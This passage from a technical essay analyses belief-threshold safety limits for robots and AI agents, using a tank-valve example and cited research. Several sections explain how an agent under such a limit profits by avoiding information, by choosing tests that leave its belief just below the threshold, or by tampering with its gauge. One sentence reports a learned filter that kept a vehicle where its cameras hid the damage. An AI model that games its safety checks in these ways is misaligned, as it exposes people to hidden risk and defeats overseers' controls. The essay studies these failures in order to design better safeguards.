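A planner that checks a formula before the robot moves must assume something about measurements the robot has not yet received. Han and colleagues assume that each measurement will equal its predicted value. Ho and colleagues widen the planned distribution to cover the different estimates the robot might have at each step. In both cases, an unlucky measurement can leave the robot with a belief that breaks the limit, even though the plan passed the check. A designer who wants the limit to hold whenever the robot acts must have the robot check it again each time it acts.

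Zhitnikov and Indelman deal with this gap by setting two thresholds, δ and ε. A sequence of beliefs is acceptable if every belief in it gives the safe states a probability of at least δ, and the probability of receiving observations that lead to such a sequence must be at least 1 − ε. Suppose the robot plans to read the gauge once and then open the valve whatever the reading, and the designer applies the δ threshold to the belief at the moment of opening. If δ is 99 percent, only "clear" readings meet the threshold. They occur in 81.5 percent of runs, so the plan is acceptable only if ε is at least 18.5 percent. If ε is zero, the belief must meet the δ threshold after every possible reading.

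The same construction can require an agent to gather information. *Simplified Continuous High Dimensional Belief Space Planning with Adaptive Probabilistic Belief-dependent Constraints* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2023) requires the information gained over a whole plan to exceed δ with probability at least 1 − ε. A robot mapping a building could use this test to decide when to stop exploring.

An agent trained by trial and error may not learn to wait for information. *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents* (Christoffersen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that should make sure people have what they need before they leave home. If other cues predict when someone will want an umbrella, rewarding the robot for the right outcome gives it no reason to find the person and ask.

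An alternative was tested on a simulated scavenger hunt. The agent searches several rooms for a hint that identifies one of three markers, then makes a guess it cannot take back. Guessing before it is certain counts as a failure. During training, a planner that tracked beliefs produced examples of correct behaviour, and a neural network learned to imitate them from images. The network succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, compared with at most 5 percent for agents trained on rewards. One of the reward-trained agents found the hint in nearly every run but never learned to use it.

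The trained network does not calculate an explicit belief, so it has no number to compare with a limit. The designer instead has a measured success rate, which depends on the surroundings. Christoffersen and colleagues trained the network on floor plans with three to six rooms, and it succeeded in only 36 percent of trials with 18 rooms.

### Average belief and actual success

A belief limit restricts the agent's probabilities, but the worker beside the tank cares about the pressure. Zamir and Moses (2020), in *Probably Approximately Knowing*, prove an exact link between the two. Let φ be a fact that should hold when the agent acts, such as "there is no pressure". Then

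P(φ holds when the agent acts | the agent acts) = the agent's expected belief in φ when it acts.

The theorem covers actions that the agent takes at most once in a run. This is a mild restriction, because a designer can treat "the third time the robot opens a valve" as an action of its own. The proof has four steps:

1. Sort the runs in which the agent acts by the information i that it has at that moment. Each run belongs to exactly one group.
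2. By the law of total probability, P(φ | acts) = Σᵢ P(i | acts) × P(φ | i, acts).
3. Assume that, given the information i, whether φ holds is independent of whether the agent acts. Then P(φ | i, acts) = P(φ | i).
4. P(φ | i) is the agent's belief in φ when it has the information i. The sum is therefore its average belief, weighted by how often it acts on each piece of information.

The independence condition in step 3 holds if the agent's information determines whether it acts. It also holds if φ concerns only the past or present. The tank's pressure at the moment of opening concerns the present, so the theorem applies even to a robot that tosses a coin after an alarm to decide whether to act.

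The theorem can fail without this condition. For example, an agent with no information tosses a fair coin to decide whether to act, and φ is the statement "the agent is not acting". Before the toss, the agent's belief in φ is one half, yet φ is false every time it acts.

The same thing can happen with statements about consequences. Suppose opening a valve injures someone within the next minute 2 percent of the time, and leaving it shut injures no one. A robot that decides by tossing a fair coin estimates a 1 percent chance of injury before the toss. That meets a 1 percent limit, but someone is injured in 2 percent of the cases where the robot opens the valve. The designer should therefore have the robot calculate the probability of injury assuming it opens the valve.

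The theorem also assumes that the agent's belief comes from the same probabilities that govern the runs. If an opponent makes some of the choices, those choices have no probabilities until we fix the opponent's strategy, and the theorem then holds for each strategy separately.

### The firing example

Zamir and Moses illustrate the theorem with two agents, Alice and Bob, who should fire at the same moment. Alice learns at the start whether to go ahead. If she should, she sends Bob two messages, each with a 10 percent chance of getting lost. If Bob receives at least one, he replies "yes" and fires in the next round. Otherwise he replies "no" and does not fire. His reply also has a 10 percent chance of getting lost. Alice fires regardless of what she hears. The requirement is that, when Alice fires, both fire with probability at least 0.95.

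Bob misses both messages with probability 0.01, so the actual probability is 0.99. Alice can be in any of the following positions when she fires:

| What Alice hears | Share of the runs in which she fires | Her belief that Bob is firing |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.891 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.100 | 0.99 |
| "No" | 0.009 | 0 |

Her average belief is 0.891 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0 = 0.99, as the theorem implies. The protocol comfortably meets its requirement, although in 0.9 percent of these runs Alice fires when she is certain that Bob will not.

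If she holds her fire after a "no", the probability that both fire, given that she fires, rises to 0.99 / 0.991, or about 0.99899. This eliminates no successful runs, because Bob would not have fired in those runs anyway. More generally, an agent raises its success rate by not acting when its belief is below average.

This approach can go too far. If Alice also refrained from firing when she heard nothing, she would succeed every time she fired. But Bob would then fire alone in 9.9 percent of the runs in which Alice had meant to go ahead. A requirement that applies only when the agent acts doesn't cover the harm caused when it holds back.

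### Sufficient but not necessary

Under the independence condition, keeping to a belief limit every time is enough to limit how often harm actually occurs. If the robot never opens a valve when its belief in pressure exceeds 1 percent, its average belief in pressure when it opens the valve is at most 1 percent, and so is the actual probability of pressure at those times. Similarly, if a judge convicts only when at least 95 percent sure of guilt, and the judge's probabilities are correct, at least 95 percent of the people convicted will be guilty.

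The converse is false, because an agent can achieve the required success rate while its belief almost never reaches that level. In a version of Zamir and Moses's construction, 1 percent of tanks are under pressure, and a gauge shows "certified" for 0.1 percent of all tanks, none of them under pressure. It shows nothing for the rest. A robot that opens every tank finds no pressure 99 percent of the time. But when the gauge shows nothing, its belief that there is no pressure is 0.989 / 0.999, or 98.999 percent. The robot therefore falls just short of 99 percent certainty in 999 openings out of 1,000. By making "certified" rarer, we can bring the share of openings that reach 99 percent as close to zero as we like. It can't be exactly zero, because beliefs that average 99 percent can't all be below 99 percent.

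However, the agent must often have a slightly lower level of belief when it acts. Zamir and Moses prove that if the fact holds with probability at least 1 − e² when the agent acts, the agent's belief in the fact is at least 1 − e in at least a 1 − e share of the cases in which it acts. With e = 0.1, a 99 percent success rate means the agent is at least 90 percent sure of the fact at least 90 percent of the times it acts.

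This holds because a success rate of 99 percent means that the agent's doubt, which is 1 minus its belief, averages 1 percent. If its doubt were above 10 percent in more than a tenth of cases, those cases alone would push the average above 1 percent. By the same argument, a 99 percent success rate means that the agent is at least 50 percent sure in at least 98 percent of cases. To guarantee 99 percent belief in 99 percent of cases, the designer would need a success rate of 99.99 percent.

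If the designer accepts a small risk that the safety condition is false when the agent acts, the agent no longer has to know that the condition holds. It only has to be nearly certain in most of the cases where it acts, which Zamir and Moses call "probably approximately knowing". This offers little protection to a rare group of people who face a high risk, because the few cases where the agent acts despite high doubt may all involve them.

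### Three limits of 1 percent at the tank

Suppose the designer requires that the probability of pressure, given that the robot opens the valve, be at most 1 percent. Opening only on "clear" gives 5 / 815, or 0.6 percent, which leaves some room. If the robot also opens on a fraction q of alarms, the condition is

(5 + 95q) / (815 + 185q) ≤ 0.01.

The largest q that satisfies it is 3.15 / 93.15, or about 3.4 percent, which is roughly one alarm in 30. About 0.76 percent of the robot's openings then follow an alarm, when it believes with 51 percent probability that there is pressure. The rest follow a "clear" reading, when that probability is 0.6 percent. The average over all openings is 1 percent, as the theorem requires.

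Run-level, conditional and belief limits of 1 percent therefore allow different behaviour. For each 1,000 tanks, with a run defined as one tank, the most permissive policies that still open on every "clear" reading give:

| What must be at most 1 percent | Alarms on which the robot may open | Pressurised tanks opened | Harmless tanks opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probability that a run includes opening a pressurised tank | 5.3 percent | 10 | 815 |
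| The probability of pressure, given that the robot opens the valve | 3.4 percent | 8.2 | 813 |
| The belief in pressure at each opening | none | 5 | 810 |

The conditional limit also lets safe openings dilute dangerous ones. Suppose the operator adds 1,000 tanks that everyone knows are empty, and the robot opens them all. The conditional limit now covers 2,000 tanks, and the robot may open on 14 percent of alarms instead of 3.4 percent. For the worker beside a tank with an alarm, the only change is that the robot is four times as likely to open it. Under a belief limit, the extra tanks make no difference.

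### Choosing the number

One way to choose a belief limit is to weigh the costs. Suppose that opening a harmless tank gains g and opening a pressurised one loses c. When the probability of pressure is p, opening is worthwhile if (1 − p)g ≥ pc, which means that

p ≤ g / (g + c).

Any belief limit above zero implies a ratio between the loss from an accident and the gain from acting. At a limit of 1 percent, the loss is 99 times as large as the gain. If the accident could kill someone and the gain is a few minutes of saved work, 1 percent is far too high. Calculating the implied ratio is a useful way to check a limit chosen as a round number.

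Courts similarly require different degrees of belief for different kinds of case. Zamir and Moses interpret proof beyond reasonable doubt as requiring very strong belief in guilt, while a civil court in the UK needs only a "balance of probabilities". If the limit is set by weighing how bad each possible mistake is, a limit of 50 percent treats the two mistakes as equally bad. A much stricter limit for criminal trials implies that convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one.

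The formula assumes that the agent must decide now. If it can gather more information with little effort, it often should, even when its belief already meets the limit. A belief limit alone gives the robot no reason to read the gauge again.

The designer can also work backwards from a run-level limit. If an agent acts at most n times and its belief in harm is at most τ each time, then by the theorem and Boole's inequality, the probability of any harm is at most nτ. With a run-level limit of 1 percent over 20 tanks, the belief limit is 0.05 percent, the same as each tank's share under an even split.

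A limit on the probability of harm from each action can still allow frequent harm over many actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) tested guardrails that rejected any action whose estimated probability of harm exceeded a threshold. Over 10,000 simulated episodes, a guardrail with access to the true probabilities kept deaths near zero when the threshold was small enough, but deaths were common at a threshold of 10 percent. A more cautious guardrail, which tended to overestimate harm, rejected almost every action, so both deaths and rewards were low.

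Another approach is to set the threshold from data. *CORA* (2026) describes a safeguard for software that operates a phone for a user. A model gives each proposed action a risk score between 0 and 1, and the software acts only if the score is at or below a threshold. The designers calibrate the threshold to control the average rate at which the software carries out harmful actions, so the score does not have to be an accurate probability. But the target is again an average, and it includes the steps where the software does not act.

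In the tank example, data would not determine the exact belief limit. After a single reading, the robot's belief that the tank is under pressure is never between 0.62 and 51 percent, so every limit in that range produces the same behaviour. The choice matters when the robot can take several readings. After one alarm and one "clear", for example, its belief is 5.5 percent, so it may open under a 6 percent limit but not under a 5 percent one.

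A fixed limit can also leave an agent with no permitted action, as when a car is already skidding and has no safe option. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) compares two kinds of threshold for this situation. Under an absolute threshold of 0.6, an action must give at least a 60 percent chance of avoiding the unsafe states. Under a relative threshold of 0.6, it must give at least 60 percent of the best available chance. If the best action has a 75 percent chance, the relative threshold also permits actions with only a 45 percent chance. A relative threshold always permits at least one action, but it allows more risk when the situation is already dangerous. A designer can instead keep the absolute threshold and have the agent take the safest available action when none meets it.

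Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, also measure risk against an alternative. They propose an AI system that answers questions without pursuing goals of its own, and a guardrail that checks its answers. The guardrail withholds an answer if giving it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold α. The log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. Doubling a small risk adds about 0.7 to the log-odds, whether the risk rises from 1 to 2 percent or from one in a million to two in a million. A designer who is much more worried about the first change would also need an absolute limit on risk.

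Bengio and colleagues use a separate parameter, A_safe, to define when the deployment as a whole is dangerous. It has to be separate from α because a system that gives millions of answers, each within α, could still make serious harm likely. Their theory does not determine the value of A_safe.

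## When a belief limit makes ignorance pay

A belief limit governs what an agent may do with its information but not how much information it has to collect. An agent that gains from acting may therefore do better by not looking. Suppose the belief limit at the tank is 10 percent, and the robot earns one point for every valve it opens, whatever the pressure. Without a gauge, its belief in pressure is exactly 10 percent at every tank, so it may open them all. With the gauge, it may open only after a "clear" reading, because an alarm raises its belief to 51 percent. For 1,000 tanks, the expected results with no gauge and with three different gauges are:

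| Gauge | Valves opened | Pressurised tanks among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 |
| Weak: detects a tenth of pressurised tanks, no false alarms | 990 | 90 |
| Ordinary | 815 | 5 |
| Perfect | 900 | 0 |

The value of information is the expected reward with it minus the expected reward without it. In an example from the textbook section *The Value of Information and Control*, knowing the weather before deciding whether to take an umbrella raises the expected utility from 77 to 91, so the information is worth 14. For the robot, the ordinary gauge is worth −0.185 points per tank and a perfect one −0.1. The robot would give up as much as 0.185 points per tank to go without the ordinary gauge, even though that gauge prevents 95 accidents in every 1,000 tanks.

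The limit does not have to equal the robot's starting belief for this to happen. Any limit from 10 percent to just under 51 percent gives the same results for the ordinary gauge. If the limit is 5 percent, the robot may not open anything without a gauge, so the gauge becomes worth 0.815 points per tank. The robot avoids information when its present belief already lets it act and seeks it otherwise.

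### Blau's dilemma

Operations researchers argued about this effect for more than a decade. Chance-constrained programming, which Abraham Charnes and William Cooper developed in the 1950s, finds the best plan that meets a requirement with at least a set probability. Suppose a company must have a 90 percent chance of meeting the winter's demand for fuel, which is 100 tonnes in nine winters out of ten and 1,000 tonnes in the tenth. It can comply by always storing 100 tonnes. If it gets a perfect forecast and the requirement then applies to the updated probabilities, it has to store 1,000 tonnes whenever the forecast shows high demand. Its average stock rises to 190 tonnes, so the free forecast leaves it worse off.

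Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example of a chance-constrained problem in which

0 > EVSI > EVPI.

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) and the expected value of sample information (EVSI), such as an imperfect reading, are never negative in ordinary decision theory, and EVPI is always at least as large as EVSI. Blau's example violates both rules. The robot loses 0.01 points per tank with the weak gauge and 0.1 with the perfect one, so both gauges have negative value and the perfect one is worth less. The ordinary gauge is worse for the robot than the perfect one because false alarms keep the robot from opening 90 harmless tanks. Whether EVSI is higher or lower than EVPI therefore depends on the sensor, but no gauge can have a positive value for a robot that already opens every valve.

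Blau called the dilemma "apparent" and suggested a resolution, but also used it to raise wider objections about Bayesian and classical statistics. Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, complained that he had sketched these contrasts without developing them.

The next dispute was over whether rewriting the limit as a utility function removes the anomaly. In 1985, R. Jagannathan proposed a utility function that does. LaValle replied in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* (1987) that the rewritten problem is not equivalent to the original, so it does not refute Blau. Jagannathan answered in *Response* (1987) with a counterexample to LaValle's claim that the utility function had to be linear in one of its arguments. Nau then used one of Jagannathan's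 numerical examples in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987) to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

The tank example supports LaValle's general point. Suppose a penalty of 10 points for each pressurised tank the robot opens replaces the 10 percent limit. Opening a tank is then worth 1 − 10p points on average, where p is the probability of pressure, so it is worthwhile exactly when the limit would have allowed it. But the robot's expected score over 1,000 tanks now rises with the quality of its gauge, from 0 without one to 90 with the weak gauge, 765 with the ordinary one and 900 with a perfect one. A limit and a penalty can therefore lead to the same action at every belief but give the robot different incentives to gather information.

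Hogan, Morris and Thompson made a broader criticism of this kind in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981). They compared chance-constrained programming with stochastic programming with recourse, which puts a cost on correcting a shortfall. Building on a distinction between mathematical and economic equivalence, they argued that replacing costs with limits loses much that is useful in practice. They called chance-constrained programming "seriously deficient as a modeling technique" and found little evidence that people applied it with enough care. Charnes and Cooper objected in their *Response to “Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming”* (1983) that the critics' simple example was in error. Hogan, Morris and Thompson answered in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* (1984) that this was a side issue and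 did not affect their conclusions.

### Why the robot cannot ignore the gauge

Free information is normally harmless because an agent can ignore it. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent who maximises expected utility should always accept free, relevant information. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, points out that Good assumed the agent is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and argues that an agent who doubts it will do so may have to refuse the information. The robot at the tank updates perfectly, so its aversion to the gauge has another cause.

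With two readings and two actions, the robot has four possible plans: always open, never open, open only on "clear", and open only on an alarm. The first two ignore the gauge and are the only plans available without it. If both remain permitted, the best of the four plans is at least as good as the better of the first two, so the gauge cannot have a negative value.

A run-level limit of 10 percent, set before the reading, still allows "always open", because that plan meets pressure in exactly 10 percent of runs with or without a gauge. The robot loses nothing by having the gauge, but the limit also lets it ignore the alarms. A belief limit applies again after the reading and rules out "always open", because that plan includes opening when the robot believes pressure is 51 percent likely. A planner that reapplies a run-level limit each time it replans creates the same problem.

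Sulganik and Zilcha (1996), in *The Value of Information*, study the general case, in which the permitted actions depend on the signal an agent receives. They start from David Blackwell's 1953 theorem that adding noise to a source of information never makes an agent better off if the permitted actions are fixed. They show that this can fail when the signal changes what is permitted, even if the less noisy source permits more actions after every signal. For example, suppose a light unlocks one of two tools, and an accurate light always unlocks the tool that is useless in the present state. A light that unlocked a tool at random would unlock the useful one half the time. The random light would still be better if the accurate light also unlocked another useless tool, and so permitted more actions.

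They also give a condition that guarantees that better information never hurts. If noise can turn signal y from the better source into signal z from the worse one, every action permitted after z must also be permitted after y. Having no gauge is the extreme case, where noise turns both "clear" and an alarm into the same blank signal. The robot may open after the blank signal, so the condition requires that it may also open after an alarm. A belief limit that protects the worker beside the tank must forbid this, so it cannot meet the condition. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) finds the same distinction for agents that work with a set of probability distributions. Information never has negative value if the agent may ignore the signal when choosing an action, but it can have negative value if the agent must act on the signal.

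Requirements on the true state do not have this defect. Pozzi, Malings and Minca (2020) explain in *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints* that a designer can represent "never open a pressurised tank" as an infinite loss for that combination of action and state, and that the ordinary theorem holds for any table of losses. No such table can represent a rule that depends on the agent's belief. They compare such a rule to a team of policemen who keep a building shut once its probability of failure passes a threshold. Even an owner who plans to ignore an inspection then has reason to fear it, because the police will act on the result.

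### What a manager would pay not to know

Pozzi and colleagues work out how strong the incentive can be for the manager of a structure that may be damaged. A repair costs 1 unit. A failure would cost the manager 3 units, so without regulation the manager would repair only if the probability of failure exceeded one third. Society puts the cost of a failure at 10 units, so the regulation requires a repair when that probability exceeds 10 percent. Just below this threshold, the manager does nothing and expects to lose 0.3 units. Just above it, the manager must spend 1 unit on a repair, which is 0.7 units more.

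In Pozzi and colleagues' example, a manager just below the threshold would pay up to 14 percent of the cost of a repair to prevent a free but noisy inspection. If the inspection revealed almost nothing, the manager would pay up to 35 percent. A tiny change in belief is about equally likely to go up or down, so the inspection carries an even chance of the 0.7 jump. Just above the threshold, a manager would pay 35 percent of the repair cost to get the same inspection, because it offers an even chance of escaping the regulation. Pozzi and colleagues call this second effect information overvaluation. It wastes money that society would prefer to spend on better inspections.

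Li and Pozzi (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints*, extend the analysis to a manager who makes repeated decisions, which they model as a POMDP. The value of inspecting today then depends on what inspections will be available later, so they calculate it under two extreme assumptions, that none ever will be or that one will be available at every step. They also calculate the value of permanent monitoring as a whole. Avoidance and overvaluation can occur in all these settings. In their model, the manager decides freely whether to inspect but shares every result with the regulator and must obey the rule about repairs, so the appeal of ignorance does not come from hiding results.

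Pozzi and colleagues mention a real case, described by Steve Rayner, of an environmental clean-up that took few field samples to minimise the chance of contradicting a computer model that predicted success. The law can create a similar incentive when it punishes recklessness (knowingly exposing others to a risk) more severely than negligence, which does not require knowledge of the risk.

### Choosing a favourable test

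Suppose the operator makes the robot read the gauge, and the gauge gives an alarm. The robot's belief in pressure is 51 percent, so it may not open the valve, and it now wants more information. If it can choose the second test, it does not want the most accurate one. For the 185 alarms expected per 1,000 tanks, three possible tests give:

| Second test | Valves opened | Pressurised tanks among them |
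|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 90 (48.6 percent) | 0 |
| Ordinary gauge, read repeatedly until belief falls below 10 percent | 95 (51.4 percent) | 5 |
| Designed to leave belief at exactly 10 percent | 100 (54.1 percent) | 10 |

The designed test passes all 90 harmless tanks and 10 of the 95 pressurised ones. After a pass, the probability of pressure is 10 / 100, which just meets the limit. The robot opens ten more tanks than it would with the perfect test, and all ten are pressurised. The middle row assumes independent errors and no limit on the number of readings. Under those assumptions, a robot can gain in this way without a specially designed test, by reading its existing gauge repeatedly and stopping as soon as the result allows it to open the tank.

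*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses this kind of choice using a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty. With a perfect investigation, the judge convicts 30 percent. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent, and the judge convicts all 60. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, sees the full result and reasons correctly.

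What the prosecutor and the robot cannot change is the average belief. Let b(s) be the belief in state s before a test, and b_o(s) the belief after result o. By Bayes' rule, b_o(s) = P(o | s) b(s) / P(o), so the expected belief after the test is

Σₒ P(o) b_o(s) = Σₒ P(o | s) b(s) = b(s),

because the probabilities of the results in any given state add up to one. For the ordinary gauge, "clear" contributes 0.5 percentage points to the average belief in pressure and an alarm contributes 9.5, which adds up to the original 10 percent. The same holds for a whole series of tests, even if the robot picks each one in the light of earlier results and stops whenever it wants, since no single test changes the average. The proof assumes that testing does not alter the state and that the robot's probabilities are correct.

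The chance of crossing a threshold has no such protection. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that any spread of beliefs with the right average can result from some test. The only constraint on the robot is therefore how much it can fit below the limit. Let p be its present belief in pressure, τ the limit and q the probability that it will be allowed to open. Whenever it opens, the probability that there is no pressure is at least 1 − τ. These cases cannot account for more than the total probability of no pressure, which is 1 − p. So q(1 − τ) ≤ 1 − p, or

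q ≤ (1 − p) / (1 − τ).

After an alarm, the bound is 0.486 / 0.9, or 54.1 percent, and the designed test reaches it. A test can reach the bound only if it leaves the robot's belief exactly at the limit whenever the robot opens, and makes the robot certain of pressure whenever it does not. Similarly, the prosecutor's investigation leaves the judge indifferent when convicting and certain when acquitting.

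If the belief already meets the limit, the robot can open with probability 1 by learning nothing. Avoiding information and selecting it therefore both solve the same problem, and the starting belief determines which the robot will choose.

None of this breaks the belief limit. By Zamir and Moses's theorem, at most 10 percent of the tanks the robot opens can be under pressure, however it chooses its tests. A strict limit also leaves little to gain from designing the test. If the limit is 1 percent and the robot chooses one test for each tank from the start, the best design lets it open 909 tanks per 1,000, compared with 900 for a perfect test. However, the operator loses the benefit expected from testing. If the operator thinks one accident cancels the benefit of ten openings, the designed test's 100 openings and 10 accidents give no net gain, whereas the perfect test gives a net gain of 90.

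### Charging for expected harm

Pozzi and colleagues' main remedy is to make the agent bear the cost of the harm. In their example, a fine of 7 units for a failure would raise the manager's loss from 3 units to the 10 that society assigns to it. The manager would then choose to repair at a 10 percent probability of failure without being forced to, and would value inspections as society does. A 70 percent subsidy for repairs would also move the manager's threshold to 10 percent. If the two were combined, the fines could fund the subsidies. Under their assumptions about how many structures need repair, this would take a fine of about 4 units and a subsidy of 30 percent.

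The regulator can collect the fine after a failure or charge in advance in proportion to the probability of failure. The advance charge depends on belief, as the limit does, but rises linearly instead of jumping at a threshold. Since no choice of tests can shift the average belief, a manager who would not act on test results cannot lower the expected charge by staying ignorant.

At the tank, a penalty of 10 points per accident makes the limit redundant. A smaller penalty added to the limit would also change the robot's behaviour. At 2 points, the robot slightly prefers the ordinary gauge to no gauge, with an expected 0.805 points per tank against 0.8. Any penalty above 1 point also makes a perfect second test the robot's best choice, because each extra opening under the other tests then loses more points than it gains. But an agent that bears a partial penalty may still prefer to go without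 an imperfect test. The manager already loses 3 units from a failure and would still give up units to avoid the noisy inspection.

Both the charge and the limit weigh accidents against openings, though the limit does so implicitly: at 10 percent, it implies ten openings per accident. If the designer dropped the limit and set the charge too low, at 1.9 points, the robot would open after every alarm. Keeping both is safer because the limit protects the worker if the charge is too low, and the charge reduces the robot's incentive to avoid or manipulate its tests.

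### Requiring the agent to look

A designer can also require the robot to read the gauge before it opens any valve. With the 10 percent limit, this cuts accidents from 100 to 5 per 1,000 tanks. Pozzi and colleagues note that building codes can require owners to collect data. They add that a code could even prescribe a formula for the value of information to society and force owners to buy any inspection worth more than it costs, but they expect this to be controversial.

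The duty has to specify how good the information must be. A robot that must use a gauge but may choose which one will choose the weak one, and 90 of its 990 openings will then happen under pressure. The duty also doesn't change the robot's preferences, so a robot that loses points whenever the gauge gives an alarm still has a reason to neglect the gauge's upkeep, or to tamper with it so that it always reads "clear".

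A gentler option is to reward the robot for taking readings. Any reward above 0.185 points per reading would make it accept the ordinary gauge at the tank. But if the robot can take unlimited readings, it can collect the reward repeatedly, so the designer has to limit the number of rewarded readings.

### Fixing the tests in advance

If the designer decides before the run which tests the robot will take and how often, the robot cannot stop testing at a convenient moment. With this gauge, that alone makes little difference. A robot that must take exactly two readings at each tank opens 901 valves per 1,000, and one that may take any number of readings opens 910. In both cases, about 10 of the opened tanks are under pressure.

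Who chooses the test matters more than when they choose it. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the persuader commits to a test before seeing any result and must report the result honestly. They give clinical trials as an example, because researchers must register the design before enrolling patients. Registration prevents a company from changing the design after seeing the data, but the company can still choose a design that favours its drug. Letting the persuader withhold some results does not change the model's outcome, as long as the receiver knows which test was run and can verify whatever the persuader discloses. The tank's designer should therefore give the choice of test to someone who gains nothing when the valve opens.

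## When the belief does not match the world

A robot can take every reading it should and still be wrong about the pressure, because it calculates its belief from assumed error rates. If those rates are wrong, the robot can stay within its belief limit at every tank and still open more pressurised tanks than the limit implies.

### Calibration

An agent's probabilities are calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a probability of 10 percent, the event happens in 10 percent, and likewise for every other figure:

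P(event | the agent's probability is p) = p.

Zamir and Moses's theorem assumes beliefs that come from the true probabilities, but calibration is enough for the part that matters to the operator. If a calibrated robot decides whether to open the valve based only on its probability that the tank is under pressure, then the share of opened tanks that are under pressure equals the average probability it assigned to them.

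A belief can be calibrated without being informative. If 10 percent of tanks are under pressure, a robot that ignores its gauge and gives every tank a 10 percent probability of pressure is perfectly calibrated. Calibration over all tanks also does not guarantee calibration within each group. Suppose half the tanks come from a plant where 20 percent are under pressure, and half from a plant where none are. The 10 percent estimate is right on average, but workers at the first plant face twice that risk.

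### A floor on certainty

With the original error rates, three "clear" readings in a row bring the probability of pressure down to about 0.002 percent. Now suppose that each tank has its own gauge and that 1 percent of gauges are stuck on "clear". The other 99 percent have the usual independent errors. After n "clear" readings from one gauge, the probability of pressure is

0.1 × (0.99 × 0.05ⁿ + 0.01) / [ 0.1 × (0.99 × 0.05ⁿ + 0.01) + 0.9 × (0.99 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.01) ].

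The term 0.05ⁿ shrinks quickly, but the 0.01 beside it stays the same however often the robot looks.

| "Clear" readings in a row | Probability of pressure if no gauges are stuck | Probability of pressure if 1 percent are stuck | Probability that this gauge is stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 percent | 0.73 percent | 1.2 percent |
| 2 | 0.034 percent | 0.17 percent | 1.4 percent |
| 3 | 0.002 percent | 0.15 percent | 1.5 percent |
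| 10 | almost zero | 0.31 percent | 3.1 percent |
| 50 | almost zero | 6.9 percent | 69 percent |

After the third reading, further "clear" readings raise the probability of pressure. A working gauge gives a false alarm one time in ten when the tank is not under pressure, so a gauge that never gives one is probably stuck. Readings from a stuck gauge contain no information about the tank, so the robot's belief drifts back towards the original 10 percent.

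An alarm can therefore be reassuring, because it proves that the gauge is not stuck. Three "clear" readings and one alarm, in any order, leave a 0.018 percent probability of pressure. An unbroken series of "clear" readings, however long, leaves a much higher probability.

In the shift of 20 tanks, the run-level limit of 1 percent allowed the robot to open a tank only if its belief that the tank was pressurised was at most 0.05 percent. A robot that leaves stuck gauges out of its model opens a tank after two "clear" readings, when it calculates a 0.034 percent probability of pressure. The true probability is five times as high, so the probability of opening a pressurised tank during the shift is about 2.5 percent instead of 0.5 percent. The operator would be slow to notice, because the expected number of pressurised tanks in 1,000 such openings is only 1.7 instead of 0.3.

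Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, worked out the same effect for police line-ups. In their model, the suspect has a 50 percent chance of being guilty, and a witness picks a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one 13 percent of the time. But in 1 percent of line-ups, a flaw in the procedure leads 90 percent of witnesses to pick the suspect, whether or not they are guilty. No number of unanimous witnesses can then establish guilt with 95 percent certainty. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 has the flaw, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a court acquitted a defendant if every judge found them guilty.

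If a faulty sensor still responds a little to the true state, confidence falls as the fault becomes more likely, but rises again once there are enough readings to use the weak signal.

### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

The tank's designer wrote the model and can add stuck needles to it, but many robots now learn their models from data. A latent world model is a neural network that compresses camera images and other observations into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how the robot's actions will change that state. A latent safety filter uses such a model to check each proposed action, and replaces the action with a safer one if the model predicts a failure.

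Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, point out that a learned model may have no place for a quantity that its training data do not reveal. In a POMDP, a robot that cannot measure a temperature still has a belief about it. A learned model may contain nothing that corresponds to temperature, so the robot cannot even be uncertain about it. They describe two kinds of failure:

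- In an estimation gap, the observations do not reveal whether the system is violating the safety requirement now.
- In a prediction gap, the robot can recognise a failure once it has happened but cannot reliably foresee it.

In an experiment on estimation gaps, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72 °C. With only a colour camera, the filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, it lifted the pan every time.

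In one simulation, a vehicle heats up inside a hot region, but colour images show the damage only after the vehicle leaves. A safety filter trained on colour images alone learned to keep the vehicle in the hot region, where the images did not show the damage. A filter that also had infrared images drove the vehicle out before it overheated.

In the test of the prediction gap, the robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A colour camera shows a spill clearly, but not whether the bottle contains rice. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model predicted less than a 20 percent chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made that mistake once.

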